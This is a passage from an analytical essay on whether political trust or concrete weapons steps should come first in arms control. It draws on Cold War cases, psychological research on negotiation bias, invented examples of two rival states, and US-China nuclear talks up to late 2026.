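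Even then, American leaders did not all respond alike. In January 1989, Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the new president, George H. W. Bush, said publicly that the Cold War was not over, and the administration spent months reviewing its policy. Walsh points out that Bush later agreed to reshape NATO in ways that would reassure Moscow but gave little economic help, which the Soviet Union arguably needed more. Democrats in Congress wanted to offer more aid, but Bush blocked them. Even when a costly signal changes what a government believes, its leaders may still be unwilling to pay for aid.

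### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but said he would go ahead whatever Moscow did. Eight days later Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles, take 503 long-range missiles off alert, and stop nuclear tests for a year. The two governments signed no treaty covering these steps and arranged no inspections to confirm them.

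Political change came before Bush's concrete steps. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and Moscow had supported Washington over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. These changes weaken what looks like the best case for taking concrete steps first. Bush acted within weeks, while the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken about nine years to negotiate. Bidgood and Revill show that Bush was also responding to a new danger. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and American officials worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Bush wanted those weapons in safe storage more than he wanted proof of good intentions.

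The steps also suited both governments for other reasons. The American navy already wanted to remove some nuclear missiles from its ships, and NATO allies were pressing for the withdrawal of short-range weapons. Many senior officials in Moscow still doubted that the offer was genuine and had to be persuaded. A Soviet official put the savings from Gorbachev's measures at about 11 billion roubles, which may have helped. Bush handled the announcement with more care than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television.

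Moving quickly meant doing without inspectors, so neither government could confirm how many warheads the other had destroyed. No treaty has ever limited these short-range weapons. Rivals that trusted each other less, or had more to lose if the promises were false, would have found the arrangement much harder to accept.

### Counting forty years of events

Historians argue over single cases, but some political scientists have tried to measure the whole relationship. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) studied the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 onwards, using three collections of event data. Researchers build such collections from news reports, scoring each government's acts towards another on a scale from hostile to cooperative. Adding up the scores for each month or other period shows how each government treated the others over time. Goldstein and Freeman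 then used vector autoregression, a statistical method that estimates how far each government's behaviour depends on its own recent behaviour and on how the others have recently treated it.

Goldstein and Freeman found that the American, Soviet and Chinese governments all reciprocated, and that relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". Their later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), describes the three powers' behaviour as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine.

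The mix makes initiatives easy to misjudge. Suppose, as an invented example, that each month's cooperation by Arden or Borland equals 60 per cent of its own level the month before plus 30 per cent of the other's. Arden makes a single gesture worth 10 points. A month later Borland's cooperation has risen by only 3 points, and Arden's critics say the gesture has failed. But Borland's reply encourages Arden, habit keeps both going, and Borland's extra cooperation eventually adds up to about 43 points. If Borland copied only 10 per cent of Arden's cooperation instead of 30, the total would be about 8.

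Goldstein and Freeman also used their estimates to compare strategies, and found that a version of GRIT in which the initiator keeps increasing its cooperation did best. This supports Osgood, but only if governments would respond to a deliberate peace campaign as they had responded to ordinary diplomacy. Researchers also disagree about how strong reciprocity was. Crescenzi and colleagues list studies of the superpowers that found it to be a general norm, studies that found it only in some relationships, and studies that found none.

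*Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, by Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, is less encouraging about Gorbachev's unilateral initiatives. It examined how cooperatively the Soviet Union behaved towards the United States in each of the 504 months from 1948 to 1989. Soviet cooperation jumped by about 35 points when Gorbachev took office in March 1985, from about −18 to about +17 with American behaviour held neutral. The months in which he announced unilateral initiatives showed no further effect. Reagan's arrival did not mark a turn towards confrontation in American behaviour, because the downturn had begun under Carter.

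The study supports the view that a political change came first and the steps followed. But it measured Soviet actions, so it cannot show whether the initiatives changed American minds. It also looked for the initiatives' effect in the months when Moscow announced them, and the example of Arden and Borland shows how much such a test could miss. Schneider and colleagues add that a start date of December 1984, before Gorbachev formally took power, fits the data almost as well, which makes it difficult to separate his influence from a thaw already under way.

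### What came first in each case

| Case | What came first | What followed | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Kennedy's speech and halt in atmospheric tests | Hotline, Limited Test Ban, small cutbacks | The Cuban crisis had already changed both governments |
| 1972 | Weapons limits, then principles three days later | Limits outlasted détente; principles did not | The limits asked little of either side |
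| Vienna, 1973–89 | Demand for agreed troop figures | No cuts | Neither side badly wanted them |
| Helsinki to Stockholm, 1975–86 | Accepted borders and notice of exercises | Compulsory inspections | Gorbachev's arrival |
| Test halt, 1985–87 | Soviet halt | No American halt; later talks on testing | General thaw revived the talks |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet concessions in negotiations | Elimination of a class of missiles, with inspections | NATO's missiles, or Soviet economic need |
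| Troop cuts, 1988 | Unilateral Soviet promise | More American trust, then a treaty in 1990 | The revolutions of 1989 |
| Withdrawals, 1991 | End of the Warsaw Pact and a failed coup | Matching withdrawals without inspection | Both governments wanted the cuts anyway |

The eight rows provide less evidence than eight independent cases would. They all concern the same two rivals, and Gorbachev was in power for at least part of six of them. If his arrival caused both the steps and the improvement in relations, every step he took would look effective even if none was. The cases also influenced one another. Soviet officers who had accepted inspectors under the Stockholm rules were better prepared for the INF Treaty, and experience with that treaty made it easier to inspect troops and tanks in 1990. Leaders also choose when to act, so the result of a step taken when the other side seems ready to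 respond is weak evidence of how the same step would work with a more hostile rival. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, warns against concentrating almost entirely on Gorbachev, since the conflict had been changing for decades before him.

Comparing similar acts at different times avoids some of these problems. In October 1979 Brezhnev announced that he would withdraw 20,000 troops and 1,000 tanks from East Germany, but two months later NATO still decided to deploy new missiles in Europe. Gorbachev's withdrawals of 1988 were larger and had a much greater effect. His two halts to nuclear testing are a closer match. When he stopped tests in 1985, the United States kept testing. He stopped them again in October 1991, and according to the physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, this prompted members of both parties in Congress to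 introduce a bill to halt American tests. Bush signed it a year later. The second halt succeeded when relations were friendlier, which favours the view that politics comes first, although relations had improved partly because of what Gorbachev had done since the first halt.

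## How a different starting point is mistaken for unwillingness

American officials saw Gorbachev's 1985 halt in testing as a manoeuvre, and the Soviet document on space weapons suggests they were at least partly right. But a government can draw the same conclusion about a rival that wants an agreement and expects to start from a different point.

Arden's officials think disclosure is the obvious place to start, since nobody can cap missiles without knowing how many there are. They see this as simply how one negotiates over weapons, not as Arden's preference. When Borland skips disclosure and talks about partnership, the easiest explanation they can find is that Borland doesn't want a treaty. So they repeat the request more firmly and make further meetings depend on it. Borland's officials find it equally obvious that no country hands a map of its missile bases to a government that won't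 call it a partner. They see a request for targets turn into an ultimatum, so they harden their own demand for partnership, and Arden's officials take this as proof that Borland doesn't want a treaty.

This mistake begins with what the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward called "naive realism." People who believe they see a situation objectively expect any reasonable person to agree with them. When someone doesn't, they tend to blame ignorance, irrationality or bias.

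### An exchange between two willing governments

Suppose both governments would sign the same treaty tomorrow if they could reach it.

| Move | Why it seems reasonable to the side that makes it | What the other side concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Arden asks for a list of Borland's missile sites before talks open | A treaty needs numbers, and an honest government has no reason to hide them | Arden wants targets and offers nothing for them |
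| Borland asks for a joint declaration of partnership first | Only a government that accepts Borland can be trusted with the list | Borland wants prestige and is changing the subject |
| Arden cancels further meetings until it has the list | More talk would reward delay | Arden never meant to treat Borland as an equal |
| Borland moves some missiles and adds a pledge against superiority to its demand | Arden may be planning a strike, so a bare declaration is no longer enough | Borland is hiding missiles and raising its price |

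Arden's analysts could underestimate Borland's willingness even if their arithmetic is correct. Suppose they start with a 50 per cent chance that Borland wants a treaty, and assume that a willing government would hand over the list four times in five and an unwilling one only one time in five. When Borland refuses, their estimate falls to 20 per cent, and after a second refusal to about 6 per cent. But suppose that even a willing Borland would disclose first only one time in ten, and an unwilling one only one time in twenty. Two refusals should then lower the estimate from 50 per cent to about 47. The analysts are also wrong to treat the refusals as separate evidence, because Borland had the same reason for both.

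UNIDIR's *Perceived Images*, a study of American and Soviet assumptions in disarmament, uses the term "meta-image" for what one side assumes the other thinks of it. A wrong meta-image would explain the analysts' error. They know Arden isn't planning an attack and assume Borland knows it too, so they rule out fear as a reason for Borland's secrecy.

Governments have drawn such inferences about either order. A 1985 American statement, published by the Federation of American Scientists, called weapons a symptom of the rivalry with Moscow rather than its cause. It said the Soviets wanted to concentrate on arms control to gain an advantage, since military power was their main strength and only Western governments faced public pressure to make concessions. Thirty years earlier, Moscow had wanted to start with a political declaration and Washington with inspectors. Neither country always favored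 the same order, and each could find a selfish motive for whichever order the other preferred.

### Who makes the proposal

People can turn against terms they would otherwise like because a rival has offered them. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, describes a street survey he ran with Constance Stillinger and other colleagues in the 1980s. They told American pedestrians about a plan to halve long-range nuclear weapons at once and abolish all nuclear weapons over the next 15 years. The plan was Gorbachev's, but the researchers told only some people so. They told others that it was Reagan's and the rest that it came from a group of unnamed strategy analysts. They counted only the answers of people who had not already heard of the plan.

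When respondents thought the plan was Reagan's, 90 per cent considered it even-handed or favourable to the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when they thought it came from analysts and 44 per cent when they thought it was Gorbachev's. Compared with attributing the plan to analysts, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's took away 36, so suspicion of the adversary had a much larger effect than loyalty to the president.

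But, as Ross accepts, knowing who made a proposal also helps people judge it. A Soviet leader would be unlikely to offer terms that hurt his own country, and he might have left something out. According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986), Moscow offered its 50 per cent cut in return for a halt to Reagan's missile defence programme, so a pedestrian who suspected a catch would have been right about the real offer.

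In a second study, Ross and his colleagues described two compromises to Stanford students who were pressing their university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Under one, the university would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African army or police. Under the other, it would sell all its shares in companies that did business there in two years if apartheid remained in place. The immediate sale was judged the bigger concession by 85 per cent of students when they believed the university was about to adopt the two-year deadline, 69 per cent when neither plan was imminent, and only 40 per cent when they believed the immediate sale was about to be adopted. A hidden catch is a less likely explanation here because the students could read both plans, though they might have reasoned that the university would choose whichever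 plan hurt it less.

If governments react as the students did, Borland may value a declaration of partnership less once Arden offers it.

These experiments tested pedestrians and students, but the evidence that diplomats are immune to reactive devaluation is weak. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, reports three large experiments in which groups were as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation and two related biases. Kertzer also compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and on the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how much the two groups differ. Still, a government can study a proposal for months and ask its author questions, while the pedestrians had a few minutes.

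### What each superpower thought the other wanted

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) asked whether the arms race was a Prisoner's Dilemma. He surveyed the US Senate and people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and compared their answers with the two governments' public declarations. His evidence suggested what he called a "perceptual dilemma", in which each superpower most wanted mutual disarmament but thought the other would rather stay armed while its rival disarmed.

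In terms of the two games Jervis described, each side has Stag Hunt preferences but believes the other has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. A player with those preferences would arm whatever its rival did, so the safe reply is to arm as well. Each government then sees the other arming, as it predicted. A dispute over order fits this misunderstanding well. If Arden discloses first, Borland briefly holds the kind of one-sided advantage that Arden thinks Borland wants, and Borland has the same worry about going first.

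Plous has better evidence of what Americans believed than of what Soviet leaders wanted. People standing in for Soviet leaders can report only what they think the leaders would have said, and declarations are a poor guide to secret plans, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Senators also had a reason to tell a researcher that they favoured disarmament. Other researchers questioned Australian politicians, business people, soldiers and peace groups, and these outsiders more often saw an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma in which both superpowers wanted an advantage.

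Evangelista's reading of the American documents also contradicts Plous's model in the case of 1955, because a government in Deadlock does not prefer mutual disarmament. The perceptual dilemma may still describe many officials in both capitals, even if it does not describe every government they served.

### Dulles and the Soviet troop cuts

A hostile belief can survive years of contrary evidence if its holder has an explanation ready for each piece. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) looked for this in John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti took about 3,500 statements about the Soviet Union from 434 public documents, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He scored them on how hostile Dulles thought Soviet policy was, how strong and how successful he thought the country was, and how good or bad he thought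 it was in general.

Across half-year periods, Dulles tended to see more Soviet weakness and failure when he saw less Soviet hostility, with correlations above 0.7. His general opinion of the Soviet Union stayed bad throughout and barely correlated with how hostile he thought its policy was. He attributed Moscow's friendlier acts to weakness and failure rather than to a change in its character.

In May 1956 Moscow announced that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men. A reporter asked Dulles whether he would prefer the Soviet Union to keep them in uniform. He said he would rather have them "standing around doing guard duty than making atomic bombs", which suggests that no troop cut was likely to impress him.

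Dulles may have been right about the motive, since the Soviet economy needed workers. But weakness could explain any concession. If a hostile but struggling Soviet Union was as likely to cut its army as a peaceful one, the cut gave Dulles no reason to change his mind, and Moscow had no obvious way to reassure him.

Holsti's analysis is also limited by its reliance on Dulles's public statements. Dulles had to hold NATO together and persuade Congress to pay for it, so he may have sounded more certain in public than he was. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Dulles and Eisenhower changed their view of the Soviet Union in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. On that evidence, Dulles was slow to change his mind, but Holsti overstates how closed his system of belief was.

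### Reassurance that divides its audience

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested whether ordinary people interpret reassurance the same way. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Kydd's model implies that a sufficiently costly act should persuade even the suspicious. In the experiments, beliefs changed most among those who needed reassurance least. Suspicious respondents tended to dismiss the signal, so a costly step pushed opinion further apart.

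This is a serious problem for steps-first advocates. If Arden scraps 200 missiles, Borland's doves may be delighted while its generals, who control the missile sites, remain unmoved. The result weakens the steps-first case less if the doves hold office or can outvote the generals. It is also based on a single agreement that had already bitterly divided Americans, and on the reactions of people who had no duty to judge Iran correctly.

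Committees may be even slower than individuals to change their minds. In an experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised it less after new information. Resolve is not the same as hostility, but a cabinet that has decided Borland is stubborn will probably be slow to notice a change.

Career pressure adds to the problem. Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals, and about a quarter reported professional pressure to take a harder line on China. An official who wrongly gives a rival the benefit of the doubt may look naive for years, while one who is too suspicious may escape blame because it is hard to prove that a treaty was possible.

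### The opposite error

Seeing the dispute from the other side, as is usually advised, does not always encourage cooperation. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) found that when members of the Chinese and American publics took the other country's perspective, they often favoured escalation instead. If Arden's officials imagine themselves in Borland's place and conclude that they would attack, they will prepare to be attacked. Abbe (2026) adds in *Perceiving a Competitor* that American observers tend towards egocentric bias, so they may apply their own assumptions when they imagine the rival's position.

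Perspective-taking can also make an official too generous. Just as Dulles could explain any Soviet concession as weakness, a charitable official in Arden can explain any refusal by Borland as fear. The official might say that Borland won't disclose its sites or install a hotline because it is frightened, and that if it builds a base during the talks, Arden must have alarmed it. An official who reasons like this has also stopped learning from what Borland does. If Borland built 20 missiles a year, its arsenal would grow from 100 to 160 during three years of patience.

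A government that wants no treaty has good reason to present its refusal as a precondition. Refusing outright would annoy its allies and voters. If it instead demands something the other side will not accept, as with the "joker" clauses of the 1950s, it can keep talking about peace. Its condition will sound much like one that a frightened government would set.

Germany's demand for equal rights in 1932 rested on a real grievance. Versailles had implied that other countries would disarm after Germany did, and they had not. Hitler's government inherited the demand and the grievance, but meant to rearm whatever the conference decided. A British diplomat who treated the demand as a dispute over sequence would have been right in 1932 and wrong a year later, though the demand's wording had hardly changed.

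A government may also want a deal that serves a different purpose from the one it claims. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations spoke of strategic stability, in which neither side has reason to strike first, while adapting the idea to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour. Soviet negotiators would have underestimated how competitive the American position was if they had taken the principle at face value, and would have missed the agreements Washington was willing to sign if they had dismissed it as a pretext.

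Officials in the same government can disagree about whether they want a deal. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, describes him seeking an arms agreement in Reagan's second term while subordinates of the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, suspected him of wanting to trade away missile defence. Whether the US government was willing to make a deal would have depended on which side was winning that argument.

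### Signs that tell the two apart

A demand's wording reveals little, so Arden has to watch what Borland does when its excuses and its fears would lead to different behaviour.

| Sign | More likely in a dispute over order | More likely in a refusal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when Arden meets the demand | Borland takes the step it promised | Borland finds a new demand | A few historical cases |
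| Response to an offer of parallel moves | Borland accepts if it can check Arden's part | Borland still insists that Arden go first | Supported by theory, but the cases are ambiguous |
| Whether Borland names what would satisfy it | It names an act that Arden could perform | It stays vague, or names something impossible | A few historical cases |
| What Borland does when a step costs it little | It usually cooperates | It refuses, or cooperates for show | Laboratory games, with mixed historical cases |

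In 1955 Washington withdrew its own terms after Moscow had moved towards them. This suggested that Washington did not want an agreement, and Evangelista's documents later supported that inference. But a sincere government can also ask for more once it gets what it wanted. If its rival agrees too quickly, it may decide that it asked for too little. It may also value a concession less once it is on offer, as the Stanford students did.

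A condition that some officials intend as an obstacle can also lead to an agreement. The journalist Strobe Talbott, whose book *Deadly Gambits* is reviewed in the essay *War, Peace, and Arms Control*, described Pentagon officials who favoured Reagan's zero option partly because they expected Moscow to reject it. Gorbachev accepted it in 1987, and Washington signed a treaty on those terms.

Parallel moves should appeal to a government whose only objection is to going first. In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to combine an atomic ban with a control treaty. This looked like a willing government's answer, but Western governments refused it over its weak inspections. Arden will learn something from Borland's answer only if the two steps carry similar risks and each side can check the other's step.

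A specific condition is useful because Arden can meet it and see how Borland responds. In 1956 Stassen said that an agreement had to open up the Soviet Union, so Moscow knew what he wanted, though it was unlikely to agree. In 1962, by contrast, Semyon Tsarapkin would not describe the missiles each side could keep until the West had accepted the idea in principle. Arden can write a pledge that neither side will seek superiority if Borland asks for one, but if Borland asks for an end to Arden's "hostile attitude", only Borland can decide when that has happened. Borland's condition may also be vague only because its negotiators are waiting for their leaders to agree on principles.

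Low-risk steps have the best experimental support. In Yamagishi and colleagues' coin games, fear did not stop most people from cooperating when they could do so safely. Refusing a safe step is therefore a bad sign. Accepting one tells us much less, since Moscow signed the biological weapons convention and continued a secret weapons program.

Suppose a willing Borland would accept a hotline nine times in ten, and an unwilling one that wants to look reasonable would accept it seven times in ten. If Arden starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that Borland is willing, acceptance raises that estimate only to 56 per cent, while refusal lowers it to 25. Arden should still be careful about treating a refusal as unwillingness, because even a willing Borland may turn down the hotline to avoid conceding that small steps come first.

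Nobody seems to have tested the four signs together on real negotiations. A fair test would score many talks using only what diplomats knew at the time, then check the scores against archives opened later. Without such a test, the historical examples are suggestive at best, because anyone who knows how a negotiation ended can find signs that pointed to that outcome.

How sure Arden needs to be that Borland is willing depends on what Borland has asked for. If Arden would lose 1 point by making a declaration, and the declaration would lead a willing Borland to a treaty worth 10, Arden should offer it whenever the chance that Borland is willing exceeds 10 per cent. If Borland demands deep cuts, and an unwilling Borland could exploit them to make Arden lose 30 points, the chance has to exceed 75 per cent. Being wrong about the declaration would lose Arden only 1 point, so meeting that part of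 the demand is a fairly low-risk way to see whether Borland keeps its promise or adds another condition.

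## China and the United States on nuclear weapons

Arden's insistence on disclosure and Borland's on partnership simplify a real disagreement between American and Chinese officials. Tong Zhao, then a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described it in a 2011 article for The Diplomat, after observing unofficial talks between experts from the two countries. The Americans wanted to build trust from the bottom up, expecting cooperation on small, specific problems to teach each side about the other and make larger agreements possible. The Chinese preferred to work from the top down, because they thought the two countries should first recognise each other as friends and partners, and that cooperation on specific policies would work only after that.

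If trust must come before concrete steps, as China holds, Chinese officials have to keep judging the relationship with the United States, and any American ambiguity gives them a reason to hold back. Zhao warned that under this approach, disputes over the South China Sea, Japan, Korea or arms sales to Taiwan could stop the two governments from discussing nuclear weapons. Thirteen years later, China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States, citing arms sales to Taiwan.

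### Why each side prefers its own order

American officials learned arms control over decades of dealing with Moscow, in which specific limits and inspections eventually produced results. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, notes that Americans also tend to judge honesty by openness, so they suspect a government that keeps its forces secret of bad intentions. Starting with small, concrete steps also means the two governments don't have to settle the future of Taiwan first.

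China's preference owes much to the size of its nuclear arsenal, which was small for decades. In 2011 Zhao listed threats that might defeat it, including a conventional first strike, missile defences and better surveillance from space. Nobody knew how effective these would become. A treaty limiting existing interceptors would give little protection against those built twenty years later, so Chinese leaders had reason to care more about whether the United States would want to threaten them than about what weapons it had.

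Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds a historical reason in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025). He recalls that in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to bring China into the Limited Test Ban Treaty before China had tested a bomb. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, the Chinese government responded in 1964 by calling the treaty a "big fraud" meant to preserve the three powers' monopoly. China had conducted 45 tests and the United States 1,050 by the time China signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996. Many Chinese officials concluded that the strongest powers finish their own weapons work and then write rules for everyone else.

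The two sides also mean different things by "strategic stability". In the West, it usually means that neither side could disarm the other by striking first, so neither has much reason to fire early in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports that Chinese nuclear experts largely accept this meaning but that China's political leaders never have. The leaders use the term for the stability of the whole relationship, by which they mean above all that Washington should accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist with it peacefully and respect its "core interests", of which Taiwan is the most sensitive. In November 2021, Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to look into discussions on strategic stability. Nearly three years later, the official talks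 had made little progress, and the two presidents may have meant different things by the term when they agreed.

Gallagher and Zhao describe several contrasts of this kind.

| Question | Usual American answer | Usual Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is strategic stability? | Neither side can disarm the other by striking first | The whole relationship is steady, and Washington respects China's core interests |
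| What should a rival reveal? | How many weapons it has and what it plans to do with them | Whether it sees China as a partner or an adversary |
| What is a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first worth? | Little, because a government could break it in a crisis | A great deal, because it declares an intention |
| What makes an agreement hold? | Detailed terms and inspection | A good relationship, which creates the obligation |

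These differences are easy to overstate. China's leaders can accept a concrete limit while relations are bad, as they did when they signed the 1996 test ban only months after a crisis in which Washington sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan. But that treaty was open to all states and applied the same rule to each. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026), also by Zhao, notes that Beijing has been more willing to consider proposals involving all five permanent members of the UN Security Council than demands from Washington alone.

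### Chickens and ducks

American and Chinese specialists have met unofficially since the mid-1980s. Academics and former officials take part in "Track II" dialogues, and serving officials join them in "Track 1.5" dialogues. *Making the U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Dialogue Effective* (Li and Kulacki, 2011) explains why these meetings often disappointed both sides. Gregory Kulacki, who worked on China for the Union of Concerned Scientists, described them with a Chinese saying, "chickens talking with ducks". American analysts discounted China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and the Chinese participants attributed the American suspicion to arrogance.

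To reduce the confusion, experts from the two countries compiled a glossary of 1,000 nuclear terms. They could not agree on several important ones, including the difference between "minimal deterrence", which requires only enough weapons to retaliate, and "limited deterrence", which implies a larger and more flexible force. The Second Artillery, the branch of the Chinese military that then operated the country's missiles, did not work on the glossary. Chinese military texts therefore used some terms differently from the Chinese experts at the meetings, and Americans familiar with both usages suspected deception.

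Li Bin, a Chinese arms-control scholar, thought the Second Artillery avoided official talks mainly because its officers lacked experience discussing nuclear policy. He recommended Track 1.5 meetings as a place for them to learn. The Pentagon ended its support for those meetings in 2019 because the official talks had made no progress. If Li was right, that decision removed one way the official talks might have improved.

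*China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why* (Kulacki, 2024) reports on a Track II meeting in Shanghai in March 2024. The Chinese participants promised that their country would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan, and denied that it wanted as many as the United States. One of them, who had attended such meetings for years, said he had "lost heart" and thought the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. Yet the Chinese side had sent 17 people and insisted on a session for young scholars. Kulacki sees this as an investment in future negotiations that should make Americans slower to accuse China of bad faith.

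The investment was small, however, and a government that meant to avoid limits could also have made it. The experts who gave the Americans assurances may also have been sincere but wrong about their government. Zhao found that Xi had increasingly left China's traditional nuclear specialists out of decisions, and that many of them neither expected the recent buildup nor understood its military purpose.

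### Proposals without answers

In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted China to join its nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said in July that China would be happy to take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. No American president was likely to agree, since matching even the 600 or so warheads that China had by 2025 would have meant scrapping about five-sixths of the US stockpile of roughly 3,800. Fu's admission suggests that he was explaining a refusal rather than making an offer.

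In June 2023 Sullivan said the Biden administration was ready to engage China "without preconditions". *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) describes the meeting that followed in Washington on 6 November, the first of its kind in nearly five years. The American delegation asked for more openness about China's forces and for practical measures to reduce risk. The Chinese delegation stressed mutual respect and a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security". Afterwards a senior American official complained of learning nothing new. Kulacki thinks the Chinese left without any sign that Washington would give up what it called strategic competition.

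Sullivan may well have considered talks without preconditions a generous offer, but officials who wanted to settle the relationship first could see it as a refusal to discuss what mattered most to them.

At the November meeting the Americans proposed advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and ways to avoid dangerous incidents in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that by May 2024 China had given no "substantive response" and had declined a second meeting. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official who told the Senate this, was also asked about a Chinese proposal on no first use. She said other parts of the government would have to consider it, and asked how such a policy fitted with China's growing arsenal. In July 2024 China again called on the nuclear powers to sign a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first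 against one another, or at least to make that promise in a political statement.

Each government had offered the kind of first step it preferred, and neither had taken up the other's. As in Madariaga's fable of the animals' disarmament conference, each proposal would burden the other side more. Openness is riskier for China, which has fewer weapons. A ban on first use would constrain the United States more, because it keeps that option to protect its allies, while Chinese strategists increasingly expect to rely on stronger conventional forces in East Asia.

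Later in July 2024, China suspended the talks. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian blamed American arms sales to Taiwan and other conduct that he said had damaged the political atmosphere, and called mutual trust a "necessary condition" for the talks. Kulacki takes the wider complaint seriously, citing American tariffs, technology restrictions and military activity near China. But Chinese officials had been putting off a second meeting since at least May, so the suspension made an existing refusal official. Washington had also been selling arms to Taiwan for decades, including in the years when China agreed to talk.

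### The summits of 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. According to *Foreign Affairs*, Washington let the treaty lapse because it did not want limits that left China out. In April an American official said that the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals for first steps on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, adds that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

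President Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On the flight home he told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response". The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit. He said the two presidents had agreed on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and two days later the White House adopted the phrase.

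Within two months, Chinese commentators were objecting to how Washington used it. In *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026), published by the state magazine Beijing Review, Wang Peng and Long Yushuai complained that the Americans had added the words "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", which they thought would turn a framework for the whole relationship into a series of trade deals. They wanted the framework to cover Taiwan, technology and political security as well, and acknowledged that the full Chinese interpretation would require restraint that ran counter to current American policy. The Basic Principles of 1972 had a similar flaw, since Washington and Moscow signed the same words but expected different conduct.

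According to the White House, Trump used Xi's state visit to the United States in late September to urge three-way arms-control talks with Russia. China's response in October sounded contradictory. On October 15, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026), the Chinese embassy in Washington said China was open to consultations on arms control if the United States respected its key interests and created the conditions for resuming them. The next day, Sputnik reported, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that asking China to join disarmament negotiations at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, because its forces were so much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

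The two statements are compatible because the embassy was talking about consultations and Mao was talking about negotiations to reduce weapons. An American official who read only Mao's answer could easily have concluded that China would not talk at all.

On 19 November Xi hosted Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They announced no specific steps to limit weapons or manage the risks. The process began from the top down, with the leaders endorsing principles and leaving the measures to their officials.

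In his published remarks, Xi repeated China's call for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons. He did not repeat its usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will take part in arms control. The omission could reflect a change of policy, but one omission by a summit host is weak evidence, especially since Mao had restated the usual position a month earlier.

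Trump's comments suggest that China still demands cuts in private. He told Fox News that morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will get rid of 2,000 weapons. If he described the exchange accurately, China's condition has become easier to meet. Fu Cong had wanted the Americans to come down to China's level, whereas a cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,800 warheads, three times as many as China had in 2025. Trump said such a reduction would be "a hard thing" for him.

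Little seems to have happened since. On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats from the three countries would continue the work but had not scheduled three-way consultations on nuclear risks, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (2026).

### Why Beijing has held back

Wu thinks China behaves as the weaker party in the relationship, and that it puts building a retaliatory force and keeping it secret ahead of reassuring others. He expects Chinese strategists to see a shared interest in reducing risk only once they believe their weapons could survive an attack.

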